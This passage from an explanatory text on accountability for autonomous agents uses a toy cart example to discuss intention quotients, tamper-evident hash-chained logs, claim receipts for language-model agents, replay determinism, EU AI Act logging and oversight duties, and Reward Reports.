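Because soid has no model of the track, the solver can show that the cart would have gone SLOW, but not whether it would still have crashed. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) adds a model of the environment and uses it to assess how strongly a policy's choices favoured a crash. The paper uses "intention" to mean only a state of the world that the agent's behaviour works towards.

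Their method compares the policy's probability of crashing, P, with the lowest and highest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve from the same state:

```
scope of agency      σ = P_max − P_min
intention quotient   ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)
```

The scope of agency, σ, measures how much the choice of policy matters. The quotient, ρ, is 0 for the safest policy and 1 for the one most likely to crash. For a whole run, the method averages ρ over the states, giving more weight to states with higher σ.

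When the cart is at a distance of four, P is 0.1. P_min is 0, because SLOW is safe, and P_max is 1, because a cart that always goes FAST is certain to crash. So σ is 1 and ρ is 0.1. At a distance of six, σ is also 1 and ρ is 0.09, so the average quotient for the run is 0.095. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat an average of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour and 0.25 or less as evidence against it, as long as the average scope of agency is at least 0.5. The cart's average scope is 0.67 (the state after the crash counts as zero), so the run counts as evidence that the crash was not intentional.

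This doesn't show that the cart's maker is blameless. Taking a one-in-ten risk of a crash may be careless when SLOW was available and safe, and a low quotient isn't enough to tell a careless design from bad luck.

In the researchers' own case, a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states. For the crash itself, the quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, since no policy could have changed the outcome much. The method therefore generated similar crashes, varying the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and the truck, until it had enough evidence or reached a limit of 100 scenarios. It gave these results for three different driving policies:

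| Policy | Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| B | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence either way |
| C | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The method can distinguish very different policies, such as A and C. But it stops as soon as its averages cross the thresholds, and for A and C the scope of agency average had barely crossed its own. Someone who keeps adding scenarios until an average crosses its threshold may reach a conclusion that a fixed number of scenarios wouldn't support. A court would do better to set the number of scenarios and the thresholds beforehand.

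Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model of the environment and can't establish what an agent believed. A car that drives towards a person its sensors missed could look the same as one that aims at the person. They also leave aside the problem of many hands, in which a large group causes harm and it is unclear how to divide the responsibility. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) keeps the same quotient but lets the investigator describe the event with a logical formula.

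### Sealing the log

Every method so far depends on the log. One way to protect it is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the previous entry's hash. If someone changes "d = 4" to "d = 3" in an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash stored in every later entry.

Someone who controls the whole log can replace it completely. *Traceable World State* (October 2026), a design for recording and replaying a robot's view of the world, therefore calls its log tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Detecting a complete replacement requires something outside the attacker's control, such as a signature or a copy of the latest hash that another organisation holds. In *AUDITA* (2026), a system for investigating harm caused by groups of agents, the operator, the vendors and an insurer can jointly sign each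 section of the log, so that none of them can rewrite it alone. The chain contains only hashes. Personal data is encrypted and stored elsewhere, so destroying the decryption key makes the data unreadable without breaking the chain.

A seal can't protect an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a recorder for agents that use tools, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If the cart's software sent FAST to the wheels without logging it, the chain would still pass every check. A separate count of commands, kept by the wheels, could reveal the missing entry.

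Agents built on language models add a further problem, because people often see only the agent's answer. Suppose an agent reports that a cart "passed its brake test" and cites an inspection file. The file may be genuine and the agent's log intact, but the claim may come from a run about a different cart. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, use a single hash to link the exact claim, the passage it cites, the version of the source and the sequence of events that led to the claim.

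The checker caught 1,275 of 1,280 deliberate substitutions between runs, claims and sources. When claims were moved between answers, a citation with a separate log exposed only 18% of the moves. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, while the joint hash exposed 99%.

The hash can't establish that the passage supports the claim. A simple check that looked for shared words accepted all 16 claims written to fool it. A stricter check on other examples still accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims. The system also depends on the recorder being honest, since the hash covers whatever the recorder wrote down.

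Hu and colleagues separate checking the record from rerunning the agent. Reloading and checking a record took 1.31 milliseconds, while a full rerun took 16.88 seconds. *AgentTriage* (2026) diagnoses security failures in agents from the record, without rerunning them. The diagnosis depends only on the recorded events, the version of the software that interprets them, and a security policy chosen before the run, so a third party can recompute it without trusting the analyst or calling a language model. Recomputing it shows that the diagnosis follows from the record, but only a rerun can test whether the agent's model produces the recorded answers.

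### What can prevent an exact replay

Rounding can make a network's output depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and computes the score for FAST by adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the last 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. If SLOW scores 100 and ties go to SLOW, the policy chooses SLOW with the first order and FAST with the second.

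Real processors keep more digits, so this seldom changes an action. The order of additions may depend on the chip and the version of the mathematical software. With some software, it also depends on how many users' requests the server processes together, called the batch size, so the same request can get a different answer when the server is busy. With a language model, one changed word can alter all the text that follows.

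*AUDITA* deals with such differences by fixing the weights, the settings for choosing words, the random seeds, the tool versions and the simulator, so its replays match the original bit for bit. Replaying a model on a shared server would also require the same hardware and batch, or software whose results don't depend on them.

A program calculates its "random" values from a small number called a seed, so recording the seed makes its random choices repeatable. But whoever picks the seed can cheat by trying different seeds until one gives the choice they want. If a policy goes FAST or SLOW with equal probability, an operator who wants a record of SLOW needs only two attempts on average. Kroll and colleagues recommend combining values from several sources, such as a trusted outside body, the person affected, and a number to which the decision-maker has committed in advance. The seed can reproduce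 the program's choices but not a slip on the track, so the log also needs the observation that followed.

Missing sensor data is harder to deal with. If the cart estimates d from a camera image and the log keeps only "d = 4", nobody can check the estimate later. But uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second fills about 670 gigabytes an hour. Compressed video takes far less space, but most compression changes the image slightly, and the network might then give a different estimate. The cart could keep the last minute of original images and save them permanently after a collision, but they wouldn't show any mistake made before that minute. Storing only a hash of each image wouldn't allow a replay, because nobody can recover the image from the hash.

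When an exact rerun isn't possible, investigators can test everything except the network by replaying the ordinary code with the network's recorded outputs, as in Sterling's oracle traces.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 12 to 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, set duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and safety components of some regulated products. The Act doesn't require formal semantics for any system.

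Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its sale and during operation. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act doesn't list what each entry must contain. It doesn't mention execution rules, step budgets, hash chains or exact replay. A log with only the cart's readings and commands might be enough, although an investigator would then have to work out the program's steps from other evidence.

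Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's capabilities and limitations and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. A trace in familiar terms could help meet these requirements, but a good manual could also help.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to ignore or override its output, and to stop it with a button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Of the requirements in the three articles, this stop procedure is the most similar to the TIMEOUT rule, and it too depends on somebody working out which state is safe. The article also covers the risk that people rely too much on a system's output. A neat trace might increase that risk, because readers in the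 earlier studies were often confident and wrong.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Ordinary road vehicles come under separate vehicle laws, so even then the three articles won't apply directly to crashes like the ones Judson and Cano Córdoba studied.

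Recent guidance from researchers is more detailed than the Act, though it is not legally binding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that authorised people should be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions, and it assigns responsibility for each part of the record. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, results and rejected plans, and the organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

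### Why the design needs a record too

A detailed record of a run can lead people to blame the wrong person. Suppose an operator watches the cart, has a stop button, and sees each command half a second before the cart moves. The log shows that FAST appeared at a distance of four and that the operator did nothing. A reader could blame the operator, even though most people need more than half a second to react to a surprise. The log doesn't record who chose the threshold months earlier.

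People can also mistake the record for a justification. Even if the maker truthfully tells an inquiry that the cart ran the approved program and followed every rule, this shows only that the cart worked as designed, and the design may be at fault. Judson and colleagues argue that those who profit from a system should bear the costs of the harm it causes, as businesses often do when their employees cause harm. They leave open how an inquiry should weigh the program's apparent purpose against its maker's.

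Part of the answer is to keep records of the reward and the training as well. Suppose the cart learned its speed at a distance of four from a reward of −3 for each FAST, −2 for each SLOW, and a penalty of c points for a collision. SLOW leads to two more SLOW moves, for a total of −6. FAST slips one time in ten, and otherwise needs one SLOW move to finish, so its average is:

−3 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−c) = −4.8 − 0.1c

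FAST is better whenever the penalty c is less than 12. A cart that has perfectly learned the risk of slipping will therefore still go FAST if the penalty is 10, but SLOW if it is 50. So the crash may have happened because somebody chose a penalty of 10 instead of 50, and the trace of the run doesn't include the penalty.

Gilbert (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, describes a document meant to record such choices. A Reward Report sets out a system's goals, why its designers chose reinforcement learning, whom it could affect, how they built and tested it, and how they plan to maintain it. The designers update it as they learn more, so it also serves as a history of their decisions. Gilbert's example of what can go wrong is a self-driving car that ignores pedestrians because its reward covers only collisions with other cars. For the cart, two entries might read:

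```
3 March    Collision penalty set to 10. Tests on a dry track only.
20 May     Four slips in 40 FAST moves on a wet track. Penalty stays at 10
           to keep journeys short. Approved by the head of engineering.
```

These lines would show that the maker knew about the slip and that a particular person accepted the risk, which the trace could not show. An inquiry would still have to decide whether accepting it was wrong.

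The AI Act has a partly similar requirement. The maker of a high-risk system must keep an up-to-date technical file that explains the main design choices and "what the system is designed to optimise for". That file is for the authorities, while Gilbert also wants users and others affected by a system to be able to examine it and respond.

A formal tool can check one part of such a report, namely whether the reward leads to the behaviour that the designers promised. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) gives the example of a drone that carries hazardous material to a hospital. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so the best policy takes the shortest route. The designers also want it to avoid a playground with high probability. The method finds the policy that earns the most reward, then checks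 whether it meets this obligation. If it doesn't, a second algorithm adjusts the policy until it does. With a penalty of 10, the cart's program crashes in 9% of runs from a distance of six, so it would fail a requirement to avoid a crash in at least 99% of runs. The check could show this before the cart moved, provided that its model included the slip.

Designers write their own Reward Reports, so they can leave out embarrassing information. Publishing a commitment to each version would prevent anyone from rewriting the May 20 entry after a crash, but designers could still omit the entry from the start.
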